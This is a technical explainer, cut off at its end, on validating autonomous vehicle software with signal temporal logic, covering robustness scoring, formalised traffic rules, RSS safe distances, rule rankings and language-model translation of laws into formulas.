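# Validating the safety of autonomous vehicle behaviour with human-readable specifications

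## The validation problem and the logic used to state rules

Validating the safety of an autonomous vehicle means finding out whether its driving software behaves acceptably in the traffic it will meet. Engineers do much of this in simulation, because a prototype that still makes mistakes is dangerous on a public road. A simulated drive produces thousands of numbers, and someone must judge whether the vehicle drove well. Human-readable specifications are one way to do that. An engineer writes a rule of good driving, such as "always stay at least 10 metres behind the car in front", in a formal language. The rule is short enough for a colleague to read, and a computer can use the recorded speeds and positions to check whether a drive obeyed it.

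*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the setup that most of this research shares. The driving software, or whichever part of it the engineers want to examine, is the *system under test*, and the car it drives is the *ego vehicle*. The software runs inside a simulator that supplies roads, other drivers, pedestrians and sensor readings. Each run produces a *trace*, a time-stamped record of speeds, positions and other quantities. The *specification* states the required behaviour precisely enough for a computer to decide whether a trace satisfies it, and any violation counts as a failure.

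The system under test is usually a black box, a term Corso and colleagues use for any system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about directly. A driving policy learned by a large neural network is a black box even to the company that trained it, because its engineers can read every weight and still not deduce what the car will do at a given junction. According to an introduction to the subject by Stanford AI Lab, methods that analyse a network's internals have improved on small networks but do not scale to the large ones in use. Commercial secrecy can also make a system a black box. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests collision-avoidance software for ships with a method designed for component models whose compiled code hides the algorithm. In both cases, the tester can run the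 system, see what it does, and run it again under other conditions.

A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that the tester may vary, such as another driver's braking, a pedestrian's acceleration, or the error in a position sensor. The disturbances in one drive form a sequence called the disturbance trajectory, x = (x₁, …, x_N), with one entry per timestep. A probability model of the environment, whose parameters come from expert judgement or recorded traffic, gives each trajectory a likelihood p(x). If the software and the simulator stay fixed, x determines everything that happens in the drive, so the failures correspond to a set of disturbance trajectories. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this set E, so "x ∈ E" means that x makes the system fail.

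Their model of another car at a junction illustrates p(x). At each timestep of 0.18 seconds, the other car does nothing unusual with probability 0.976. It brakes or speeds up moderately with probability 0.01 each, and brakes or speeds up hard with probability 0.001 each. It may also toggle its turn signal or change its mind about turning, with probability 0.001 each. The timesteps are independent, so the likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities at each step. Ten uneventful steps have likelihood 0.976¹⁰, about 0.78. Larger scenarios need more elaborate tools. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines its scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which a quantity such as the other car's speed can be a range instead of a single number, so one short program yields many different drives.

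### The three tasks

Suppose that exactly two ten-step trajectories in a toy version of the junction end in a collision. In one, the other car brakes hard at step 3 and does nothing else unusual, which has likelihood 0.001 × 0.976⁹, about 0.0008. In the other, it brakes moderately at steps 3 and 4, with likelihood 0.01² × 0.976⁸, about 0.00008. Corso and colleagues divide black-box safety validation into three tasks, and each has a different answer in this example.

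*Falsification* is the search for any x in E. Either collision will do, and the search can stop when it has found one. This suits an engineer looking for unknown bugs. It needs no probabilities, so it can find failures that are too unlikely to be worth fixing.

*Most likely failure analysis* searches for the x in E with the highest p(x), written as arg max p(x) subject to x ∈ E. Here that is the single hard braking, which is ten times as likely as the next most likely failure.

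*Failure probability estimation* means calculating P_fail, the sum of p(x) over every x in E. In the toy case, P_fail is about 0.0009, or nine drives in 10,000. Dividing each collision's likelihood by P_fail gives the *failure distribution*, which shows that hard braking caused 91% of collisions. When disturbances are continuous, as sensor noise is, p(x) is a probability density and the sum becomes an integral.

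Corso and colleagues consider the failure probability important for certification, but errors in p affect it more than the other two results. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as the model assumes, the collision found by falsification is still a collision, but the estimate of nine in 10,000 is badly wrong.

The same survey counts a system as safe if P_fail is below an acceptable threshold, or if testers have found no failure after adequately exploring the disturbances. The second criterion depends on what counts as adequate, and Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be in a system's safety after a search finds no failures. The formulation was still in use in 2026, when Sitorus and colleagues stated the same three tasks for ships in nearly the same equations. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, reports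 that practitioners already use sampling methods of the kind used to estimate failure probabilities, and that scenarios with many variables remain hard for them.

### Verification and validation

Systems engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a product meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification was the right one and that the product is fit for its real use. For validation, NASA's systems engineering guidance has engineers keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?"

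A car that never comes within 10 metres of the car ahead passes verification against a 10-metre rule. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 10 metres in a third of a second, which leaves almost no time to react if the car ahead brakes, so the rule itself fails validation on a motorway. Rules can also be too strict. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America describe "never crash" as an insufficient requirement and raise the question of what should come after "unless". A tester who controls the other cars can always ram a stationary ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle would be at fault under "never crash".

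The research literature uses "validation" and "verification" loosely. Corso and colleagues chose "validation" to stress that they test full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions, yet the algorithms they survey check a system against an existing specification, which is verification by NASA's definition. Sitorus and colleagues observe that one literature classifies falsification as simulation-based verification, while another treats it as a goal of safety validation. Penguin Random House describes MIT Press' *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) as a textbook covering both sampling and formal methods, so its use of "validation" includes mathematical proof. Only "formal verification" has a fairly steady meaning, which is a proof that the system satisfies its specification under every disturbance the model permits. For any other term, it is safer to ask what the researchers checked,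 on which traces, and whether anyone questioned the rule.

### Signal temporal logic

Plain English is the most readable way to state a rule, but a rule such as "leave enough room again soon after someone cuts in" has no definite truth value on a trace. Corso and colleagues say testers prefer formal languages because they are less ambiguous and quick to evaluate numerically. The most common choice for vehicles is *signal temporal logic* (STL), which dates from 2004. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, present it as an extension of linear temporal logic, a language for sequences of discrete events in software and digital hardware. STL adds real time and comparisons between measured quantities. A formula with its times in seconds can be used unchanged on simulators with different timesteps, and *Generating Safety-Critical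 Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) takes advantage of this.

STL has few operators. In the formulas below, distances are in metres, speeds in metres per second, and the numbers in square brackets are seconds from now.

| Operator | Symbol | Driving sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparison | ≥, ≤ | The gap is at least 10 m. | gap ≥ 10 |
| not | ¬ | The gap is not below 10 m. | ¬(gap < 10) |
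| and | ∧ | The gap is at least 10 m and the speed at most 14 m/s. | gap ≥ 10 ∧ speed ≤ 14 |
| or | ∨ | The car is crawling, or the pedestrian is at least 15 m away. | speed ≤ 2 ∨ pedestrian distance ≥ 15 |
| always | □ or G | For the next minute the speed stays at or below 14 m/s. | □[0,60] (speed ≤ 14) |
| eventually | ◇ or F | Within 100 seconds the car gets to within 10 m of its destination. | ◇[0,100] (distance to goal ≤ 10) |
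| until | U | The car stands still until the pedestrian is 5 m away, within 30 seconds. | (speed ≤ 0.1) U[0,30] (pedestrian distance ≥ 5) |

"If A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B". The second condition of an "until" formula must come true within the time window, so a car that waits 31 seconds for a slow pedestrian still violates the formula in the last row.

Operators can also be nested, and most useful driving rules need this. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) gives two standard patterns. An "eventually" inside another "eventually" expresses a sequence of events, such as a turn signal followed by a lane change. An "eventually" inside an "always" requires a response to every trigger, as in "whenever the gap is below 10 metres, it is at least 10 metres again within 2 seconds".

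### Robustness, with a worked trace

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable drive. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with two signals and one rule: if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals pass, but adding a little noise to one of them makes it fail. The *robustness* of a trace with respect to a formula is a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. The Toyota slides give a robustness of 5 for the comfortable signal and 0.5 for the marginal one.

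The calculation starts with the comparisons and works outwards through the operators. The robustness of "gap ≥ 10" is the gap minus 10. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its two parts, because both must hold. "Always" also takes a minimum, because it is an "and" over every moment in its window. "Or" takes the maximum of its two parts, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time. "Until" first takes, for each moment in the window, the smaller of the second condition's robustness at that moment and the first condition's lowest robustness before it. Its robustness is the largest of these values.

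Consider a drive with gaps of 18, 14, 11, 9, 12 and 16 metres at seconds 0 to 5.

| Second | Gap (m) | Gap − 10 | Largest "gap − 10" from now to 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | +8 | +8 |
| 1 | 14 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | 11 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 | +6 |
| 4 | 12 | +2 | |
| 5 | 16 | +6 | |

The robustness of the gap rule, □[0,5] (gap ≥ 10), is the minimum of the third column. This is −1, so the drive violates the rule by one metre at second 3.

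The recovery rule is □[0,3] (gap < 10 → ◇[0,2] (gap ≥ 10)). Rewritten with "or", the part inside the "always" holds at a given second if the gap is at least 10 at that second or reaches 10 within the next 2 seconds. Its robustness at that second is the larger of the current "gap − 10" and the largest "gap − 10" in the two-second window. Because the window includes the current second, this is the largest value in the window, which is listed in the fourth column. The minimum of that column is +2, so the drive passes this rule, although it fails another reasonable rule about following distance. The rule applies only from seconds 0 to 3 because from second 4 the window would run past the end of the recording.

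The +2 comes from second 2, even though the gap has not yet dropped below 10 metres. A result by Fainekos and Pappas explains this. They prove that any trace that differs from this one by less than the robustness value at every moment also satisfies the formula. The drive would still pass if every gap were 1.9 metres shorter, but not if every gap were 2.1 metres shorter. In that case, the gap would already be too short at second 2, at 8.9 metres, and would reach at most 9.9 metres by second 4, so it would recover too late.

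Robustness reflects only the worst moment of a drive. A drive that dips to 9 metres for one second scores −1 on the gap rule, while a drive that stays at 9.5 metres for twenty seconds scores −0.5 and looks better. Chang and colleagues offer an alternative score for their clearance rules that adds up the violations over time, and they point out that the choice of score can change which drive ranks higher. Corso and colleagues note that units matter too, because when a formula combines metres with metres per second, the quantity with the larger numbers can dominate. The ordinary definition also measures displacement only in space, so the +2 above doesn't show how much later the recovery could have come. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) studies a version that covers space and time together.

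A drive can also satisfy a rule without testing it. If no pedestrian comes nearer than 40 metres, the rule "whenever a pedestrian is within 15 metres, the speed is below 5 within 2 seconds" has a robustness of at least +25, a high score for a situation that never arose. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) handles it by marking each variable as an input to the system or an output from it, then computing a robustness for the outputs alone, which is plus infinity when the inputs never triggered the rule.

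A good score doesn't make up for a poor rule either. Gaps of 12, 1, 12, 1, 12 and 1 metres earn +2 on the recovery rule, the same as the worked trace, because every two-second window contains a 12-metre gap. This trace passes verification even though the rule plainly fails validation.

### Monitors

A *monitor* is a program that evaluates a specification on a trace. An offline monitor works on a finished recording. Bartocci and colleagues describe an algorithm for this whose running time grows in proportion to the number of samples, which makes it practical to score very large numbers of simulated drives. Proving that a system satisfies an STL formula on all its possible traces is much harder, and undecidable even for simple classes of system. Testing with STL is appealing largely because checking individual traces is so much easier than proving this.

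An online monitor runs during the drive, so it must evaluate rules before the full trace is available. One method keeps a range of possible robustness values. After second 2 of the worked trace, the gap rule's robustness could still be anything up to +1. After second 3 it can be at most −1, so the violation is final and the tester can stop the simulation to save computing time. RTAMT, the monitoring library by Yamaguchi and colleagues, instead delays the result until the necessary data are available. The "whenever" part of the recovery rule depends on the next 2 seconds, so the monitor delivers its result for second 3 at second 5. This delay is harmless in testing but may be harmful in a moving car that relies on the monitor to trigger a fallback.

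In simulation the monitor reads the exact gap from the simulator's memory, but on a real car it has to estimate the gap. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) covers monitors that infer such quantities from camera images and attach a statistical guarantee to the result. One version estimates only the present values and assembles the history itself, while another estimates the robustness of whole temporal building blocks. On a pedestrian-crossing benchmark, the first gave tighter guarantees over short time windows, and the second gave guarantees up to four times tighter over long ones. Both met their guarantee on recorded driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo.

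### Generating and searching formulas

People write many specifications by hand, but a computer can also search for formulas, such as one that fits a set of recorded drives or describes a group of failures. The search needs a *grammar*, which defines what counts as a formula. Corso and Kochenderfer's grammar for STL has four types of expression: a truth value, a series of truth values over time, a time, and a measured value. Each rule replaces a type with something more specific. Starting from "truth value", one rule gives □[time, time] (series), another turns the series into "gap ≥ value", and filling in 0, 5 and 10 produces □[0,5] (gap ≥ 10). The grammar limits what a search can find. This one doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another, so a search could reach the recovery rule only by writing out each starting second separately.

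Even a small grammar generates too many formulas to try. With one variable, whole-number gaps from 0 to 20 and times from 0 to 5, there are 2,646 formulas with a single comparison, and joining two of those by "and" or "or" gives about 14 million. *Genetic programming* searches such a space by imitating natural selection. It begins with a random population of formulas, stored as trees, and scores each one with a fitness function that the user supplies. Formulas that score well carry over into the next generation. Mutation replaces a random branch of a tree with a new random branch, so "gap ≥ 10" might become "speed ≤ 4". Crossover puts a branch from one formula into another. In both cases the new branch must have the same type as the one it replaces, so every new formula is valid. Corso and Kochenderfer used 1,000 formulas over 30 generations. The search is not guaranteed to find the best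 formula in the grammar.

### What "interpretable" means in this literature

Corso and Kochenderfer call an algorithm interpretable if a human can readily understand its results. They ask for output that is compact and maps directly onto words and concepts. In practice, this means symbols that name something a driver would recognise, such as a gap or a turn signal, and formulas short enough to read aloud. The formula □[0,5] (gap ≥ 10) meets this standard, but a list of several hundred sensor errors does not. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, defines interpretable safety validation as the use of an interpretable algorithm to generate adversarial behaviour by other road users, but this definition does not explain what "interpretable" means.

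STL formulas use meaningful symbols as long as the engineer picks meaningful variables, but they can still be long. Corso and Kochenderfer cap their formula trees at a depth of 10, which still allows more than a hundred comparisons, though the formulas they publish are much shorter. They evaluate interpretability alongside failure rate and likelihood, and they assess it by explaining the winning formulas in English themselves.

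## Writing driving rules as formulas

Most of the rules a self-driving car must obey are already in traffic codes and court decisions, but these were written for people. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues write in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic law is usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases on thin evidence. After an ordinary collision, for example, nobody knows exactly how far apart the cars were three seconds earlier. An autonomous vehicle records the traffic around it, so testers could check its driving against exact rules if such rules were written.

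Maierhofer and colleagues turn German motorway rules into formulas in four steps. They first collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal advice, then restate each rule in exact natural language, which a lawyer can still check. Next, they define *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements about the traffic scene, such as "these two cars are in the same lane". Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula that matches the restated rule.

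### From paragraph 4 to a formula

Paragraph 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation, for example, contains two separate duties. In substance, a driver must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop if it brakes suddenly, and the driver in front must not brake hard without good reason. The team therefore writes a rule for each. The rest of this example covers the duty to keep a distance.

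In the restated version, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane, so that it hits none of them even if one or more stop suddenly. As an exception, if another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore it. Without this exception, any driver could put the ego vehicle in breach of the rule by changing lanes.

The formula needs four predicates.

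| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| same lane | The two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common. |
| in front | The other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front bumper. |
| cut-in | The other vehicle straddles two or more lanes, including the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's path. |
| safe distance | The gap is larger than a minimum calculated from both speeds. |

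The team combines them in metric temporal logic (MTL), a close relative of STL that puts time limits on true-or-false statements. Their version can also refer to the past. The operator O, read "once", means that something was true at some moment in a window before now. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, had used linear temporal logic for German rules, but it cannot express "within 3 seconds". With "cut-in begins" as shorthand for a cut-in that was not yet under way a moment earlier, the rule is:

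□ (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cut-in begins) → safe distance)

This formula means "at all times, if the other vehicle is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and did not begin to cut in during the last 3 seconds, the gap is safe". The monitor evaluates it separately for every vehicle within sensor range.

The minimum gap is the ego vehicle's stopping distance, minus the other vehicle's stopping distance, plus the distance the ego vehicle covers before it reacts. The team assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², the other vehicle can brake at 10.5 m/s², and the reaction takes 0.3 seconds. With both vehicles at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the minimum is 20 − 19 + 6, or about 7 metres. The statute contains none of these assumed values, and the paper lists them as "user-defined".

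### Testing the formula on traces

A few invented traces are enough for a first test of the formula. In one, the required minimum gap stays at 7 metres, and another car begins to cut in at second 2, leaving a gap of 5 metres. The ego vehicle slows down, and the gap grows to 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7.5 metres at seconds 3 to 6. At second 5 the start of the cut-in is still within the 3-second window, so the formula allows the 6.5-metre gap. At second 6 the window has passed, but the gap is now above the minimum, so the drive satisfies the rule.

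Suppose the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, which is a safe gap at these settings, and the ego vehicle then accelerates until the gap is only 3 metres. The English restatement excuses a short gap only if the other vehicle caused it. The formula excuses every short gap in the 3 seconds after a cut-in begins, whoever caused it, so it also excuses this aggressive driving. A lawyer's approval of the English sentence therefore doesn't extend to the formula, and the difference is easy to miss when reading either one.

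Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recorded traffic of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Only 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Either many people drive too close or the distance rule is too strict. The settings make the first explanation more likely, since they assume near-perfect brakes and a reaction faster than any human driver's, which shortens the required gap. But the required gap grows quickly when one car is closing on another. For example, a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs 24 metres.

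The rules against stopping and reversing, and the rule about leaving a lane free for ambulances in a traffic jam, all scored 100%, but no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or met a jam. The scores therefore show only that these rules raise no false alarms in flowing traffic, not that they would detect a violation. To address this, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, also build scenarios by hand in which a vehicle breaks a known rule, for example by driving through a red light.

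Their stop-sign rule shows how much an engineer has to add even to a simple instruction. The legal text tells drivers to stop and give way. The formula requires a vehicle that passes the stop line to have first stood still for 3 seconds less than 1 metre in front of it, where "still" means no faster than 0.1 m/s. A driver who stops for only 2 seconds, or only at 1.5 metres from the line, breaks the rule. At two recorded junctions, about 90% of vehicles obeyed it. The researchers consider this low because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. The offenders mostly rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just past it. Most people would call rolling through a real offence, but whether stopping slightly too late matters depends on what the validator wants to find out.

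### The safe distance in RSS

Some rules start from a safety principle instead of a statute. The best known are the *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) rules, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. According to the intersection paper, RSS has no legal basis because its rules do not come from national law. RSS is meant to define when an automated car is to blame for a collision, so it is one way to complete the requirement "never crash, unless".

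For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | response time of the rear car |
| a | the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time |
| b_r | the least that the rear car will brake after the response time |
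| b_f | the most that the front car may brake |

The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for ρ seconds before braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels during those ρ seconds, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. The last term, the front car's stopping distance, is subtracted because the rear car can use that stretch of road too. As long as the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this gap, and brakes as RSS prescribes when the gap becomes too short, provably cannot hit the car in front. The motorway rule above uses the same formula with a set to zero.

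Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 10.4 metres (the first two terms) and reaches 21.5 m/s. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 43 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² reduces that stopping distance to 38.5 metres and the safe gap to 24 metres.

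A car that follows at 30 metres breaks the rule "keep a gap from which you can stop" under one braking assumption and obeys it under the other. A reviewer could understand every word of the rule and approve it without noticing this assumption, which decides most verdicts. If the engineers assume braking of 6 m/s² but it reaches only 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car that kept exactly the required 24 metres would, in the worst case, need another 19 metres to avoid a collision. The manufacturer has a reason to prefer the higher value, because it allows closer following and produces fewer reported violations.

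The sentence that people review should state the assumption behind the rule. "At 20 m/s, keep 43 metres, assuming that this car always brakes at 4 m/s² or more" is clumsier, but it lets a brake engineer challenge the assumption. The sentence should also state the assumed response time, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 second increases the required distance from 43 to 63 metres. Engineers can also fit such numbers to recorded driving, but the result depends on whose driving they recorded.

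RSS defines both a safe distance and how a car must respond when the gap is too short, because other drivers can shorten it at any time. In the STL version in Fainekos (2023), *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, the rule takes effect when a safe gap becomes unsafe. Until the gap is safe again, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake by at least *b_r*. In one set of 1,000 simulated scenarios that Fainekos reports, the ego vehicle violated a collision-avoidance requirement in 60% but RSS in only 23%. By the standard of RSS, it was therefore not to blame for many of the collisions. In another 19 scenarios, it violated RSS without any accident, and a tester who only counted crashes would have missed these violations.

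### When rules conflict

When a broken-down car blocks a lane bordered by a solid line, the ego vehicle can either wait or cross the line. An engineer could write an exception for this case into the lane rule. But in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list every combination of rules that might conflict. The usual alternative is to rank the rules and let the vehicle break a less important one to keep a more important one.

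A ranked set of this kind is called a *rulebook*. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe it as a principled way of choosing the "lesser evil". A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked, which is honest when nobody knows which matters more, but the car may then face two plans with no way to choose between them. Halder and colleagues avoid this by ranking every rule. In their version of the breakdown, the order is:

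1. □ ¬collision
2. ◇ progress
3. □ (inside left lane boundary ∧ inside right lane boundary)

Each plan gets a penalty for each rule, which is zero if the plan obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The planner then compares plans *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. It compares the collision penalties first, moves on to progress only if those are equal, and considers the lane only if progress is also equal.

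| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the obstacle and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass it and stay partly outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass it, get furthest, and never return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane behind it | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in the lane and hit it | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Halder and colleagues use whole-number costs because, with exact costs, a plan scoring 3.005 on an important rule would beat one scoring 3.006, however badly it did on the less important rules. They sort violations into a few levels, so that speeding by 0.5 km/h can count the same as speeding by 1 km/h. This also lets them combine the costs into a single number that ordinary optimisation software can minimise. In the last column, the collision cost is multiplied by 32, the progress cost by 4 and the lane cost by 1. The lane cost never exceeds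 3, so it can't outweigh even one level of progress cost.

They also had to change how they measure robustness. The plans in the top two rows leave the lane by the same maximum distance, so they get the same ordinary robustness score on the lane rule, because that score reflects only the worst moment. The new measure also counts how long the car stays outside the lane.

The ranking of the rules matters as much as the braking value did in RSS. If staying in lane ranks above making progress, the best plan is to wait behind the broken-down car for as long as it is there. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives an example ranking with clearance to pedestrians first, then staying in lane, then the speed limit. It also reports that there is no consensus on how, or to what extent, autonomous vehicles should follow such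 rules.

Rankings are a problem for validators in particular. A monitor for the lane rule reports a violation even for the best plan in the table. To excuse the violation, the validator has to know that every other plan was worse, but a trace of one drive contains only the plan the car chose. Halder and colleagues suggest that a safety operator or an automated check should approve such manoeuvres before the car carries them out.

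Ranking the rules doesn't remove the need for exceptions either. According to German court decisions, a driver may cross a solid line only in exceptional cases, and must not cross one to pass a car that has stopped to turn left. A planner that ranks progress above the lane rule could cross the line to pass either a waiting car or a broken-down one, because both block the lane. The specification still needs a predicate that distinguishes the two.

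### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow and has to be repeated when the law changes, so researchers have tried using large language models to do it. An early attempt was TR2MTL (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), which prompts a model to translate a traffic rule into MTL by reasoning step by step. A person then checks the result. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) write in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that TR2MTL achieved strong accuracy on a curated set of traffic rules.

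For their own test, the researchers took 20 rules from the German court decisions on solid white lines. They had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical rules. They tried three methods and graded the results by hand. The model got 12 rules right when given 19 worked examples and the rule in ordinary English, and 11 when the examples and rules were in a stricter, semi-formal English. It got 15 right with no examples but with instructions to identify who does what and describe the traffic scene before writing the code.

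A lead of three rules out of twenty is weak evidence that one method is better, and the winning method failed on a rule that both others translated correctly. The errors are more informative than the scores. In one rule about a lane for traffic going "straight ahead or turning left", the model wrote "and" instead of "or". All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because none of them represented the narrow lane as the reason for the ban. The model also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition. Prolog has no built-in way to express time, which partly explains this error, and temporal logic would be a better fit.

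Before translating a law into a formula, someone has to decide when it applies. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, match each one to a catalogue of 227 scenario features. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the features that applied, but only 19% of its picks were correct. For example, it would match a provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks as well. With conventional fine-tuning, 87% of its picks were correct, but it found only 39% of the features that applied. With the team's method, which trains a short prompt for each feature, it found 95% of them, and 76% of its picks were correct.

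They then derived requirements for 896 combinations of features and compared them with requirements written by people. Word overlap scored 0.73 for things a driver must do and 0.77 for things a driver must not do, about twice the score of the best alternative. Word overlap is a weak test of a specification, since "keep 50 metres" and "keep 100 metres" share most of their words. A field trial is better evidence that the approach is useful. The team used its monitor on 20 automated driving systems in a national competition, and experts confirmed the violations it reported. It detected illegal manoeuvres across lane markings by 85% of the systems.

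*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest scoring of the three, although it covers engineering requirements in general and not traffic law. Its benchmark contains 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, each paired with an STL formula. A translation counts as correct only if the operators, variables, thresholds and times all match. Many requirements need arithmetic, such as converting "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds or "10,000 ft" to 3,048 metres, so the team trained a small model to call a calculator for such steps. It translated 51% of the English requirements and 47% of the Chinese ones correctly, compared with 31% in English for the best general-purpose model tested.

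That lead largely disappeared when people judged the formulas by meaning instead of exact form. On 100 English samples, the trained model and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 53%, and DeepSeek-V4 scored 50%. The automatic scoring had evidently marked down many correct formulas because they were written differently. The general models' remaining errors included invented operators, wrong unit conversions and mixed-up variables. The trained model mostly made errors on ambiguous events. For example, "rises above 10" could mean the moment of crossing or the whole time spent above 10.

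These general models date from the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the error rates have probably fallen. But a formula with a wrong "and" still runs without raising an error, so a validator needs a way to catch such mistakes, however rare they are. The hand-built scenarios from the intersection study would also work for this. If an engineer decides beforehand which of ten short traces should pass, a mistranslated formula will often give the wrong result on at least one.

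### Vague terms

Some legal language is hard for anyone to translate into formulas. Zin and colleagues note that legislators deliberately choose terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" to leave room for circumstances. Their model often handled such terms by producing an undefined predicate called "safe_distance". This is faithful to the law, but a monitor cannot evaluate a predicate that has no definition.

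Maierhofer and colleagues reply that statutes are only one source, and that court decisions and legal commentaries often define a term more narrowly. On German motorways, a driver may pass slow traffic on the right at "only slightly higher speed", and their formula sets the maximum difference at 20 km/h. Some thresholds are harder to defend. Their rule against obstructing traffic allows a car to travel up to 54 km/h below the speed expected on that road. Where no limit is posted and the recommended speed is about 130 km/h, a car travelling at 80 km/h complies. Nearly every recorded vehicle obeyed this rule, which is unsurprising with such a wide margin.

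In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first write the rule with an abstract "safe distance". They then define that term separately in physical quantities, using the proof assistant Isabelle to check the step. If a court later interprets the term differently, only the definition has to change. The proof can show that the definition follows from stated assumptions about braking and reaction, but not that a judge would accept those assumptions.

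Another way to handle terms like "sufficient" distance is to score them by robustness instead of setting a sharp boundary, as Manas and colleagues suggest. The scores help rank drives from bad to good, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which the score is zero. A validator can test how much that choice matters by checking the same traces against several plausible thresholds. A drive that fails at all of them is a clear violation, while one that fails at only some needs legal judgement.

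All of these replies work best when the vague term refers to something measurable. People may argue over how many metres are "sufficient", but they agree that the answer is in metres. "Careful" has no unit, so engineers can only replace it with a list of specific rules, and a car can obey the whole list and still drive carelessly. For example, if a ball rolls out between two parked cars, a careful driver slows down because a child may follow. A car that continues at the speed limit breaks no rule unless the list includes one for this situation.

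## Learning specifications from recorded driving

Even a carefully written rule contains numbers that aren't in any statute, such as the shortest acceptable gap or the time allowed to restore it after another vehicle cuts in. Engineers try to derive these numbers, and sometimes the whole formula, from recorded traffic, which contains many examples of gaps and recoveries. This is called *specification learning* or specification mining. It is easiest when the formula is already written and only its numbers are missing.

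### A template with blanks

*Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced *parametric STL*, in which an engineer writes the formula and leaves some of its numbers blank. For following distance, the template could be □ (headway ≥ p), where headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, in seconds, and p is the blank.

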